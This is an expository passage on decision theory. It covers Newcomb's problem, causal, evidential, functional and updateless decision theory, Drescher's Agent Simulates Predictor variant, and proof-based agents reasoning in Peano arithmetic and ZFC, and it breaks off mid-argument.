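# Can More Intelligence Lower an Agent's Payoff in Newcomb's Problem?

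## What links a choice to a prediction in Newcomb's problem?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent may take one box or two, and the money inside depends on what a predictor expected the agent to take. After more than fifty years of argument, there is still no agreed answer. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, partly blames authors who claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

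In Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before choosing, and this seems to lower its payoff. Whether it does depends on what links the choice to the prediction in the ordinary problem, where the agent lacks that power.

### The boxes and the two classic answers

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box (one-boxing), and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will take both (two-boxing).

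| | Opaque box full (predictor expected one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (predictor expected two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the conditions the puzzle needs. The predictor belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, so its thinking cannot causally affect their contents. The agent knows how accurate the predictor is, but not what it predicted.

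Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause. In Sjölander's notation, a CDT agent picks the act *a* that maximises E(U(*a*)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a* and changed only what the act causes. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so the CDT agent does that. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty.

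Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good the outcome is expected to be, given that the agent performs it. The quantity to maximise is E(U | A = *a*), an ordinary conditional expectation. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability *p*, both about agents who take one box and about agents who take two. Then:

- One-boxing is worth *p* × 1,000,000.
- Two-boxing is worth (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000 + *p* × 1,000, which simplifies to (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

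One-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected payoffs when *p* × 1,000,000 = (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, where *p* is the predictor's accuracy. This gives *p* = 0.5005, and above that accuracy an EDT agent takes one box. The threshold is barely above chance because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

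The threshold can be restated without assuming that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. Let *g* be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box, minus the probability that it is full if the agent takes two. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when *g* × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, or *g* > 0.001. The decision theories use the same payoffs and arithmetic but differ on what "if" should mean in the definition of *g*, and under CDT's meaning *g* is zero by definition.

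The restatement also shows why a good overall record is not enough. If 99 of every 100 people take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts two-boxing is right 99% of the time. One-boxers would still find the opaque box empty, *g* would be zero, and an EDT agent would take both boxes. For the same reason, Neal requires that, given the act, nothing else the agent knows would change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy. An agent that had worked out the prediction would fail this requirement.

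If an EDT agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take both boxes, it gives one-boxing probability zero, so its expected payoff conditional on one-boxing is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, adopt the convention that the agent ignores acts to which it gives probability zero. Under that convention, an EDT agent that starts out certain it will two-box does so, however accurate the predictor is.

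### Subjunctive dependence

EDT judges a choice only by the evidence it provides, and the standard case against it is the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Since smokers mostly have the lesion, an EDT agent refrains and gives up $1,000 for no benefit. A CDT agent smokes. Some evidentialists answer with the "tickle defence": an agent who notices her urge to smoke already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defence also makes EDT two-box in Newcomb's problem.

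Someone who would smoke in the lesion case but take only one box in Newcomb's problem needs a relevant difference between the two. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) offers a test for one that even a causal decision theorist should accept. Before the predictor examines her, a CDT agent would commit herself to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. She has no such reason to commit herself to avoiding smoking, which is harmless in this problem, because the commitment would not change whether she has the lesion. The test shows that the two problems differ in structure, but not that an agent who made no commitment should leave the $1,000 behind.

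Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the choice and the prediction subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one screen can be fairly sure of what the other shows, though neither calculator affects the other. The match doesn't require a common cause, such as a shared history of manufacture, because two calculators at opposite ends of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently, would match too.

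On this account, causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's result would have written something different had the result been different, and here the calculator also causes what she writes. Correlation alone is not dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would still have left the Tokyo calculator pink.

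Functional decision theory (FDT) uses this relation where CDT uses causation. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each possible output of its decision function, and it lets everything that depends on that output vary, including other systems that compute the same function. A CDT agent maximises E(V | do(Act = *a*)), where "do" marks an intervention, which sets one variable and updates only what lies downstream of it. An FDT agent instead maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)), so it intervenes on the output of the procedure that selects the act rather than on the physical act. Here V is the value of the outcome, P the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, and *x* what the agent has observed.

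In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function. With a 99% accurate predictor, the FDT agent therefore expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one. EDT gives the same figures, but it gets them by treating the choice as evidence of the prediction. The FDT agent smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion does not depend on its decision function.

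The account requires supposing that a function returns an output that it does not in fact return, and its proponents acknowledge that no accepted theory explains how to reason with such suppositions. A function's output on a given input is a matter of logic, so if the function returns "one box", supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Philosophers call these suppositions counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by giving the agent the graph G, and they say that deriving such graphs from observation is perhaps FDT's largest open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) adds that a full statement of FDT would need a measure of similarity between algorithms. The one-boxing verdict therefore depends on the modeller drawing an arrow from the decision function to the prediction. That arrow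 is hard to dispute for two calculators doing the same sum, but other pairs need an argument for it.

### Choosing the output of a program

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older than FDT and treats a choice as the output of a program. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code S and an input X that contains all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return an output Y. Any program that calls S on X will receive Y, so choosing Y determines how that program runs from then on. The choice also affects programs that never call S but call some S′ that always returns the same answer. Dai calls these wider effects logical consequences.

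Newcomb's problem then becomes a short program that calls a prediction routine on S, fills the opaque box accordingly, calls S itself, and adds up the money. To choose, S must estimate how likely the routine is to return "one box", first supposing that S returns "one box" and then supposing that it does not. Dai assigns this estimate to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine but does not specify how it works, because how to reason under mathematical uncertainty was an unsolved problem. If the first estimate exceeds the second by more than 0.001, S takes one box. If the subroutine treated S and the prediction routine as unconnected, *g* would be zero, and a UDT agent would two-box like a CDT agent.

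The word "updateless" refers to how the agent treats what it observes. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later version in which the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one. It reads its actual input only after choosing the mapping, then returns the output the mapping prescribes. In the standard Newcomb's problem there is nothing to observe, so choosing a mapping is equivalent to choosing an act.

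EDT and FDT recommend different choices when both boxes are transparent, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher. The predictor now fills the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about what they contain. A CDT agent does the same. The predictor expects this, so such agents almost never see the second box full. An updateless agent compares mappings from observations to actions before looking, finds that "leave the $1,000 if both are full" does best, and follows it even after seeing the million. An FDT agent also leaves the $1,000, because it treats what it sees as an input to its decision function and the predictor has modelled the function on that input.

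### Simulation, reasoning and statistics

So far, this report has described the predictor only by its accuracy. But two equally accurate predictors can relate to the agent in quite different ways, depending on how they make their predictions.

A predictor might run a copy of the agent. If the agent is a deterministic program and the copy receives the same input, both produce the same output unless the hardware fails. This predictor computes the agent's decision function. The situation closely resembles a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who each decide separately whether to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares give that game the same four payoffs as the table above.

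A choice can also cause the prediction if the predictor simulates the participant. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of human beings would require simulating their thoughts, and that, if consciousness depends only on functional organisation, a participant could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Suppose she gives probability *s* to being the simulation and cares about the money the original receives. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000; if she is the original, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing therefore causes a higher expected payoff when *s* exceeds 1/1001, and Neal concludes that CDT recommends it in this scenario. The argument does not apply to a participant who is sure she is the original.

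A predictor might instead reason about the agent's program without running it. Suppose a program starts with 1, doubles it a thousand times, divides the result by 7, and takes one box if the remainder is 2. The remainders after each doubling repeat the pattern 2, 4, 1, and 1,000 is one more than a multiple of 3, so the final remainder is 2. A predictor that notices the pattern can forecast one-boxing in a couple of lines, without doing the thousand doublings. This shortcut is sometimes available for programs, whereas Neal's claim about simulation concerns people, whose source code nobody has. A predictor weaker than the agent has to rely on a shortcut like this because it cannot run the agent to the end.

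It is unclear whether a predictor that reasons about the agent's program, rather than running it, computes the agent's decision function. If its reasoning is sound, its answer must agree with the program's. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow two calculators that compute the same function to differ in design, and they let the predictor represent the agent with a mental model or notes on scratch paper. But a proof about what a program returns is a different object from a run of the program, and the two share few steps. The prediction therefore depends on the agent's decision function if "the same function" is read loosely, but this is doubtful on a strict reading, and the doubt matters in ASP.

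The third method uses statistics about similar people. Neal's examples of usable data include age, course grades, place of birth, height and head size. He argues that such a predictor could exist with present technology and beat the 0.5005 threshold, and that it is rational to take both boxes when facing it. An EDT agent would take only one. Under the definition of subjunctive dependence, Neal seems right about this predictor, because changing the output of the agent's decision function would not change where the agent was born, and the predictor computes nothing that resembles that function.

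Nozick's original predictor, which has a record of forecasting the agent's own earlier choices and those of many similar people, is an intermediate case. If the records include choices that the same decision procedure produced in the same situation, they contain its output, just as the Paris scribe's notes contain the calculator's. The predictor still does not compute the function, but it has copied the output from something that did. How far this extends to other people's choices depends on how closely their way of deciding matches the agent's, and statistical similarity guarantees very little about that.

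### Not knowing one's own output

All of this assumes that an agent can treat its own choice as open. That may seem confused for a deterministic program, because its code and input determine its output just as two numbers determine their product, apparently leaving nothing to be uncertain about.

Yudkowsky's answer again uses two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to display the result of 678 × 987. An observer has checked every transistor in both machines but has not done the multiplication. A trustworthy source tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. She may reasonably give each number a probability of 50%, and would pay $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the Mongolian screen shows 669186. She would not pay even ten cents for a bet that returns $100 if the two screens disagree.

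She knows the complete physical state of both calculators, but seeing one screen still tells her what the other will show. If she knew the complete physical state of two separate dice before the throw, seeing how one landed would tell her nothing more about the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the result of the computation, with arrows to both screens. He says he is modelling ignorance, not claiming that an abstract product physically affects the electronics.

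*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because coherent probabilities must make a statement at least as likely as any statement that implies it. Every theorem of arithmetic therefore gets probability 1 from the start, including theorems that nobody has proved. Real reasoners need time and computing power to find such consequences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) constructs an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it computes for longer. Over time, it comes to assign high probability to provable statements well before they are proved.

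An agent's own decision is a mathematical fact of this sort. An agent can have a complete description of its own program and still not know what it will return, because finding out requires completing the very deliberation it is engaged in. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they give the FDT agent a variable for its own output, which it can represent without knowing the value. If the predictor is also a program, its forecast is another such fact. An agent that has worked out neither may think it equally likely to one-box or two-box and still be 99% confident that the forecast will match its choice. For that agent *g* is 0.98, far above the 0.001 that one-boxing requires. This value reflects what the agent knows partway through its deliberation, and more computation can change it. In ASP, the agent can compute the forecast first, while its own choice is still open.

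## How can a more powerful reasoner end up with less money?

Gary Drescher proposed ASP in April 2010, and it circulated on a decision-theory mailing list before it reached LessWrong in 2011. In a comment there, Drescher said he had distilled ASP from versions of the prisoner's dilemma with a similar problem, and gave part of the credit to Wei Dai and others who had already discussed them. The agent he had in mind follows UDT, which takes one box in the standard problem and gets the million. A CDT agent can't show whether extra computing power lowers the payoff, because it takes both boxes with or without it.

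ASP keeps the boxes and payoffs of the standard problem but changes what the predictor and the agent can do. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has, without simulating the agent in detail. The agent can simulate the predictor completely.

### The argument step by step

1. The agent can compute the prediction. It knows the predictor's program and the information the program starts from, and it has enough computing power to run the program to the end.
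2. The agent therefore treats the prediction as a settled fact, which its choice cannot alter.
3. With the prediction settled, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing.
4. The predictor can foresee all this by general reasoning about such agents, without running this one.
5. So the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

An agent too weak to compute the prediction would expect the prediction to match whatever it chose. So it would take only the opaque box, which would contain $1,000,000 if the predictor was right.

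If the agent can compute the prediction, that limits how the predictor can work. Suppose the agent takes *A* steps to choose and the predictor takes *P* steps to predict. If the agent simulates every step of the predictor before choosing, *A* is greater than *P*. If the predictor simulates every step of the agent before predicting, *P* is greater than *A*. These cannot both be true, and two programs that each waited for the other's result would never finish. In ASP the agent does the simulating, so the predictor needs a method that takes fewer steps than running the agent.

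The third step is the familiar argument for two-boxing. The argument for one-boxing relies on the agent not knowing the prediction, a condition that Sjölander, like Neal, includes in the standard problem. An agent that has computed the prediction knows whether the opaque box is full, and taking the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

The same point holds in terms of *g*, the amount by which one-boxing raises the probability of a full box compared with two-boxing. A statement with probability 1 keeps that probability under any supposition whose own probability is above zero. So an agent that has deduced that the forecast is two-boxing is certain the box is empty, whether it supposes that it takes one box or two. Its *g* is then zero, below the 0.001 that one-boxing requires. An EDT agent therefore two-boxes, and so does a UDT agent whose "mathematical intuition" now gives the same estimate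 under both suppositions.

UDT does not prevent this. A UDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million through a transparent box, because it chooses its mapping from observations to actions before looking. In ASP, however, the agent observes nothing. It deduces the prediction mathematically while it is still comparing mappings, and UDT does not require it to set mathematical conclusions aside.

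In an earlier discussion of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, Drescher doubted that this distinction means much. He asked whether someone who uses an automatic theorem prover, and sees it report that a conjecture is true, has learned the fact by mathematical reasoning or by looking at a screen. He also imagined a predictor that has simulated the universe far enough to establish that the million is in the box, and tells the agent so. The agent could then know the contents without looking, as a mathematical fact about how the universe unfolds. If looking into the box should not change the agent's choice, it is hard to see why calculating the contents should.

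The calculation has to be almost perfectly reliable before it does any harm to an EDT agent. Suppose that the agent trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time about either choice, and that its own simulation of the predictor gives a wrong answer once in a thousand runs, whatever the forecast or the choice. The simulation shows a forecast of two-boxing. If the agent takes one box anyway, either the predictor or the simulation has made a mistake, and the probability that the box is full is

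0.99 × 0.001 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

If the agent takes both boxes, the probability of a full box is about 0.00001. So *g* is still about 0.09, ninety times the threshold, and the agent takes one box. The value of *g* is the same if the simulation shows a forecast of one-boxing. On these assumptions, the agent switches to two-boxing only when its simulation errs less often than about once in 99,000 runs. Drescher's agent meets that standard because it deduces the forecast with certainty from the predictor's program.

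Whether the agent is right to treat a deduced prediction as settled is a separate question. A critic on LessWrong compared the predictor to a rock, whose state has nothing to do with the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that the prediction does not depend on the decision in UDT's technical sense. But he replied that any decision theory needs a sense of dependence that is right for making decisions, and that UDT's own conclusion is not enough to show that its sense is the right one.

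### Predicting without running the agent

Readers of the standard problem may find the fourth step the hardest to accept. Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that predicting whether a person will one-box or two-box is "you-complete", meaning that a reliable predictor must have a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the person.

Aaronson's claim concerns people, whose choices might depend on almost anything about them. If it were true of every agent, ASP could not arise, because the predictor would have to run the agent to the end while the agent was doing the same to the predictor. But the agent in ASP is far easier to predict. The predictor needs to know only that the agent will find out the prediction and then take whichever option pays more. Two-boxing pays more whatever the prediction is, so the agent will two-box.

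This reasoning covers both possible predictions, so the predictor can complete it without first knowing which one it will make, which avoids circularity. The reasoning also depends on the agent's computing power. With less of it, the agent might not discover the prediction, and the predictor could not draw the conclusion.

### Two agents facing a million-step predictor

Suppose a predictor runs for at most a million computing steps and has been right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. It uses up to 100,000 of these steps to run the agent's program. If the program hasn't finished by then, the predictor uses its remaining steps to reason about what the program will return.

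Two agents face this predictor. Each finds out as much about the forecast as its computing budget allows, then takes the option with the higher expected payoff. They differ only in their budgets. The quick agent has 1,000 steps, and the simulating agent has a billion.

The quick agent cannot run a program that may take a million steps, so it relies on the predictor's record, which favours one-boxing, and takes one box after a thousand steps. The predictor ran the same thousand steps beforehand and saw the result, so it filled the opaque box, and the quick agent gets $1,000,000.

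The simulating agent starts by running the predictor. The predictor tries to run the agent in turn, but uses up its 100,000 steps before the agent finishes simulating, so it switches to reasoning. Its own program stops within a million steps and the agent has a billion, so the predictor concludes that the agent will learn the forecast. It also finds that the agent's rule selects two-boxing under either forecast, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent finishes its simulation and sees this forecast. One-boxing would now pay nothing, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

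The predictor is right both times, and neither agent makes an arithmetical mistake. The larger budget costs the simulating agent $999,000.

The loss also depends on how the simulating agent uses the forecast. An agent that learns the forecast before it chooses can respond in four ways:

| Choice if the forecast is "one-box" | Choice if the forecast is "two-box" | Which forecast would be correct? | Payoff |
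|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | Two boxes | Only "two-box" | $1,000 if the forecast is correct |
| One box | One box | Only "one-box" | $1,000,000 if the forecast is correct |
| One box | Two boxes | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The simulating agent belongs in the top row. An agent in the second row is just as powerful and also knows the forecast, but it ignores the forecast and gets the million. The bottom row shows that no predictor can be right about every agent able to run it, because such an agent can always do the opposite of the forecast. ASP only needs a predictor that is accurate about an agent that takes the better-paying option once it knows the forecast, and the two-case reasoning above is enough to predict that agent.

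### Correct inference and running out of time

A weak predictor could also leave the box empty because the agent takes too long to decide. Suppose the predictor cannot reason about programs and can only run them. It runs the agent for a million steps and assumes two-boxing if the agent has not finished. This variant is called the limited predictor problem.

The simulating agent gets $1,000 from this predictor too, so its payoff does not distinguish the two versions. A third agent, the patient one-boxer, gets different payoffs from the two versions. It spends two million steps on an irrelevant calculation and then returns "one box" whatever the result.

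| Agent | Predictor that infers the choice | Predictor that defaults to empty |
|---|---|---|
| Quick agent: one-boxes after 1,000 steps | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Simulating agent: learns the forecast, then two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Patient one-boxer: one-boxes after two million steps | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The inferring predictor reads the end of the patient one-boxer's program, sees that the long calculation makes no difference, and fills the box. The defaulting predictor gives up and wrongly leaves it empty. Its forecast about the simulating agent happens to be correct, but it would have made the same forecast about any agent that ran for too long. Only the inferring predictor is accurate in the sense that what it puts in the box reflects what a slow agent will choose.

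With the defaulting predictor, *g* is zero for an agent that is bound to run past the limit, because the box is empty whichever option the agent finally takes. Such an agent does best to take both boxes, and recommending this is not a flaw in a decision theory. The agent loses the million because it runs too long, and it could avoid the loss by answering "one box" sooner. Answering sooner would not help an agent whose answer is "two boxes". With the inferring predictor, running time does not affect the payoff, and an agent gets the small sum because the predictor has correctly worked out that it will two-box. This is the version that threatens UDT, since the agent loses the million by reasoning as UDT recommends.

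The forum post *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* treats ASP as closer to the defaulting case. Its predictor can forecast an agent only if the agent's algorithm is below a certain level of complexity, and may make a mistake otherwise. The agent's payoff then depends on its algorithm as well as its choice, which is why the post asks whether the problem is fair. In Drescher's argument, the predictor makes no such mistake. A complete account of his predictor must still include a rule for when its reasoning reaches no conclusion, such as leaving the box empty. That rule never applies in the example above, because the predictor reaches a conclusion about every agent in the table.

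### What kind of intelligence causes the loss?

"More intelligent" could mean that an agent has more computing power, knows more about the predictor, or reasons from stronger axioms. The informal argument works only if the agent has both of the first two advantages. An agent that can run a billion steps but has no access to the predictor's program can't simulate it, so it relies on the predictor's record, as the quick agent does, and one-boxes. An agent that has the program but can run only its first thousand steps is in much the same position.

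How much computing power it takes to lower the agent's payoff depends on the predictor. Half a million steps are enough to run a predictor that takes 100,000, but not one that takes a million. Extra steps do the agent no harm until it has enough to learn the forecast. Its payoff then drops from $1,000,000 to $1,000, and a further thousandfold increase in steps makes no difference.

Computing power matters here only because it gives the agent knowledge of the prediction. The quick agent would also two-box if a bystander who had watched the predictor fill the boxes told it what was in them, and a predictor who expected the bystander to speak would leave the opaque box empty. But a bystander may stay silent, whereas an agent that uses all its computing power on the problem will work out the prediction for itself, so the predictor can count on the agent knowing it.

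Greater power lowers the payoff only if the predictor also knows how powerful the agent is. If the predictor mistakes the simulating agent for a quick one, it fills the opaque box. The simulating agent then computes that forecast, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, the highest payoff in the problem.

A reasoner's axioms determine what it could prove with unlimited time, while its computing power determines how quickly it can derive consequences from them. The informal argument doesn't depend on how strong the agent's axioms are, because running a program to the end takes only elementary arithmetic. Their strength matters when both the agent and the predictor reason by proof, because the agent can then ask whether it can prove that the predictor's conclusions are true.

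*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* separates the strength of a reasoner's axioms from the power of its oracle. An oracle here is an imaginary device that instantly answers questions no ordinary program can answer in general, such as whether a given program will ever stop. A second-level oracle answers such questions about programs that themselves consult an oracle. In one case, the agent has the stronger axioms, those of standard set theory, and the predictor has the more powerful oracle. The agent can prove that the predictor will forecast its choice correctly, so it takes one box and gets the million. When the two exchange abilities, the agent can deduce more but can no longer prove that the predictor is reliable. It takes both boxes, and the opaque one is empty.

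## Can the loss be proved in an exact model?

The informal argument describes an agent that "treats the prediction as a settled fact", and a critic can always dispute what that phrase means. An exact model replaces the phrase with two programs, an agent and a predictor, that both search for mathematical proofs. In this model, we can prove that the agent with more computing power ends up with $1,000 if it uses its proofs in a particular way.

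### An agent that searches for proofs

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes the basic design. The agent and the world are both deterministic programs, and the agent has the source code of both. In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent program once to decide what goes in the opaque box and once to see what the agent takes, then returns the payoff. Let *A* be the agent's output, with *A* = 1 for one-boxing and *A* = 2 for two-boxing, and let *U* be the payoff. The agent searches for proofs, up to a set length, of statements of the form "if *A* = *a*, then *U* = *u*". When the search ends, it performs the act with the highest proven payoff.

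In the standard problem, two such statements have short proofs:

- If *A* = 1, then *U* = 1,000,000.
- If *A* = 2, then *U* = 1,000.

Both follow from the world program alone, regardless of the agent's code, because the same output *A* determines whether the box is filled and which boxes the agent takes. The agent therefore takes one box.

The "if" in these statements is the "if" of elementary logic, so a statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since the agent returns 1, every statement that begins "if *A* = 2" is true, including "if *A* = 2, then *U* = 5,000,000,000". If its axioms are consistent, the agent cannot prove this statement and act on it. If it did, it would take two boxes and receive $1,000, and its axioms would have led to a false statement about a finite calculation. Consistent axioms of the kind used here cannot do that, because they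 are strong enough to check the calculation. The agent makes the first part of a statement true by acting on it, so the second part must be true as well.

Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) uses this design to explain how an agent could influence a prediction. Once the agent's code is written into the world program, that program has no adjustable input, so its output is constant. Nesov then considers a predictor whose program always gives the same output as the agent's but has very different code. An agent that looked only for its own code would conclude that it controls which boxes it takes but not the prediction. Nesov advises leaving dependence out of the problem description and having the agent recover it by proof. He calls a pair of statements like the two above a "moral argument" for an act.

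Proof-based agents fill part of a gap in FDT. An FDT agent relies on a modeller to draw the arrow from its decision function to the prediction, but a proof-based agent has to prove the connection itself. The connections it finds depend on its axioms and how long it searches.

### Spurious counterfactuals

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, likewise found no satisfactory theory of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow from acts the agent does not perform. Proof search is a partial substitute, but it can fail badly if the agent acts on the first recommendation it proves.

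*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) constructs such a failure. An agent receives 5 for act 1 and 10 for any other act. A subroutine supplies it with a proof, and if the proof is valid and shows that some act is best, the agent performs that act. The subroutine looks only for a proof of this statement, called *X*:

*If A = 1, then U = 5, and if A ≠ 1, then U is at most 5.*

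The second half looks false, because every other act pays 10. But it is true if the agent performs act 1, and the following argument shows that the agent will:

1. Suppose *X* has a proof. The subroutine finds it, and the agent performs act 1.
2. The payoff is then 5, and "*A* ≠ 1" is false, so both halves of *X* are true.
3. The agent's axioms are strong enough to carry out steps 1 and 2, so they prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true".
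4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system which proves "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true" also proves *X*.

So the proof exists, the subroutine finds it, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. Every line of the proof is valid, but "If *A* ≠ 1, then *U* is at most 5" is a spurious counterfactual, true only because the agent takes action 1.

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) calls such statements "silly", as opposed to "serious", and concedes that nobody could say exactly how the two differ. The agents in the rest of this section search for proofs in an order that partly protects them from spurious ones. They look first for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000 and finally $0, and they perform the first act for which they find one. If all four searches fail, they take both boxes. An agent therefore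 looks for a proof that a good act pays well before a spurious proof that it pays badly can end the search.

### Peano arithmetic, set theory and the lemma

The model uses two sets of axioms. One is Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and the principle of induction. Numbers can encode the states of a computer, so PA can prove, step by step, the result of any program that stops. "PA proves *X*" means that a proof of *X* from these axioms exists, which logicians write as □PA(*X*).

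ZFC is the standard set theory on which most of mathematics rests. It proves everything about numbers that PA does, and more. In particular, it proves that PA is *sound*, meaning that whatever PA proves is true. The proof is to form the set of whole numbers, check that each of PA's axioms holds in it, and show that the rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood. PA cannot prove that ZFC is sound, or even that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that of a stronger system.

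The model depends on a lemma about programs that stop. Let *A* be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that *A* stops within some stated number of steps. Then ZFC has a short proof of

*A* = 1 ↔ □PA(*A* = 1).

In words, the program returns 1 exactly when PA proves that it returns 1. The two directions have different justifications:

- **If PA proves that *A* = 1, then *A* = 1.** This is an instance of PA's soundness, which ZFC proves.
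- **If *A* = 1, then PA proves that *A* = 1.** The program stops, so a complete record of its run exists. PA can check the record line by line, and the checked record is a proof.

The second direction needs no confidence in PA's axioms beyond their ability to check a calculation. Only the first direction needs soundness.

"Short" here means about as long as the number of digits in the limit. A limit of a billion steps takes ten digits to write down, and the ZFC proof mentions the limit without going through the steps. The record may be enormous, because it lists the contents of the program's memory at each stage and so grows faster than the number of steps. Its size doesn't matter in this model, because the party that has to find the record can search indefinitely.

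### An agent that can prove the predictor is right

In the case where things go well, the agent has stronger axioms, but the predictor can search further. The agent looks through ZFC proofs up to some length *N*. The predictor looks through all PA proofs, which no ordinary computer could do, so the model gives it an oracle. The predictor fills the opaque box if the first proof it finds is that *A* = 1, and leaves the box empty if the first is that *A* = 2 or if there is no proof of either.

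For a large enough *N*, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The proof runs as follows:

1. The agent's search is finite, so the lemma applies to it. ZFC therefore proves that the agent one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does.
2. It follows in ZFC that the opaque box is full if *A* = 1 and empty if *A* = 2. So ZFC has short proofs that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and that two-boxing pays $1,000.
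3. The agent's search for a payoff of $1,001,000 finds nothing. If it found a proof that some act pays this much, the agent would perform the act and receive a different amount, and ZFC would be inconsistent.
4. The search for a payoff of $1,000,000 finds the proof about one-boxing. It cannot find one about two-boxing, for the same reason as in step 3.
5. The agent's run has now ended with *A* = 1. PA can verify this, so the predictor finds a proof and fills the box.

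Step 3 requires the reader to assume, from outside the model, that ZFC is consistent. The agent cannot prove this in ZFC and doesn't need to.

Extra computing power doesn't harm this agent. Raising *N* from a million to a trillion lets it search more proofs, but no finite search can reproduce the predictor's infinite one. The agent can prove that the prediction will match its choice, but it can't learn the prediction before choosing.

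### An agent that can compute the prediction

Now exchange the two systems. The predictor looks through ZFC proofs up to length *N*, and the agent looks through all PA proofs at each of its four payoffs. The predictor has become a finite program, so PA can verify its forecast by following its run. Let *F* be the forecast, with *F* = 1 for one-boxing and *F* = 2 for two-boxing. By the lemma, this time applied to the predictor, ZFC proves

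*F* = 1 ↔ □PA(*F* = 1),

and the same holds for *F* = 2. The predictor can then work out what the agent would do in either case.

Suppose that *F* = 1, so the opaque box is full. PA proves this, and therefore proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so the agent's search for the top payoff succeeds. The proof it acts on cannot be about one-boxing, because one-boxing with a full box pays $1,000,000, and PA would be unsound if it proved that one-boxing pays more. The agent therefore takes both boxes.

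Suppose instead that *F* = 2, so the opaque box is empty, which PA also proves. The searches for $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 find nothing, because the agent would act on any such proof and make its conclusion false. The search for $1,000 finds a proof about two-boxing, and the agent again takes both boxes.

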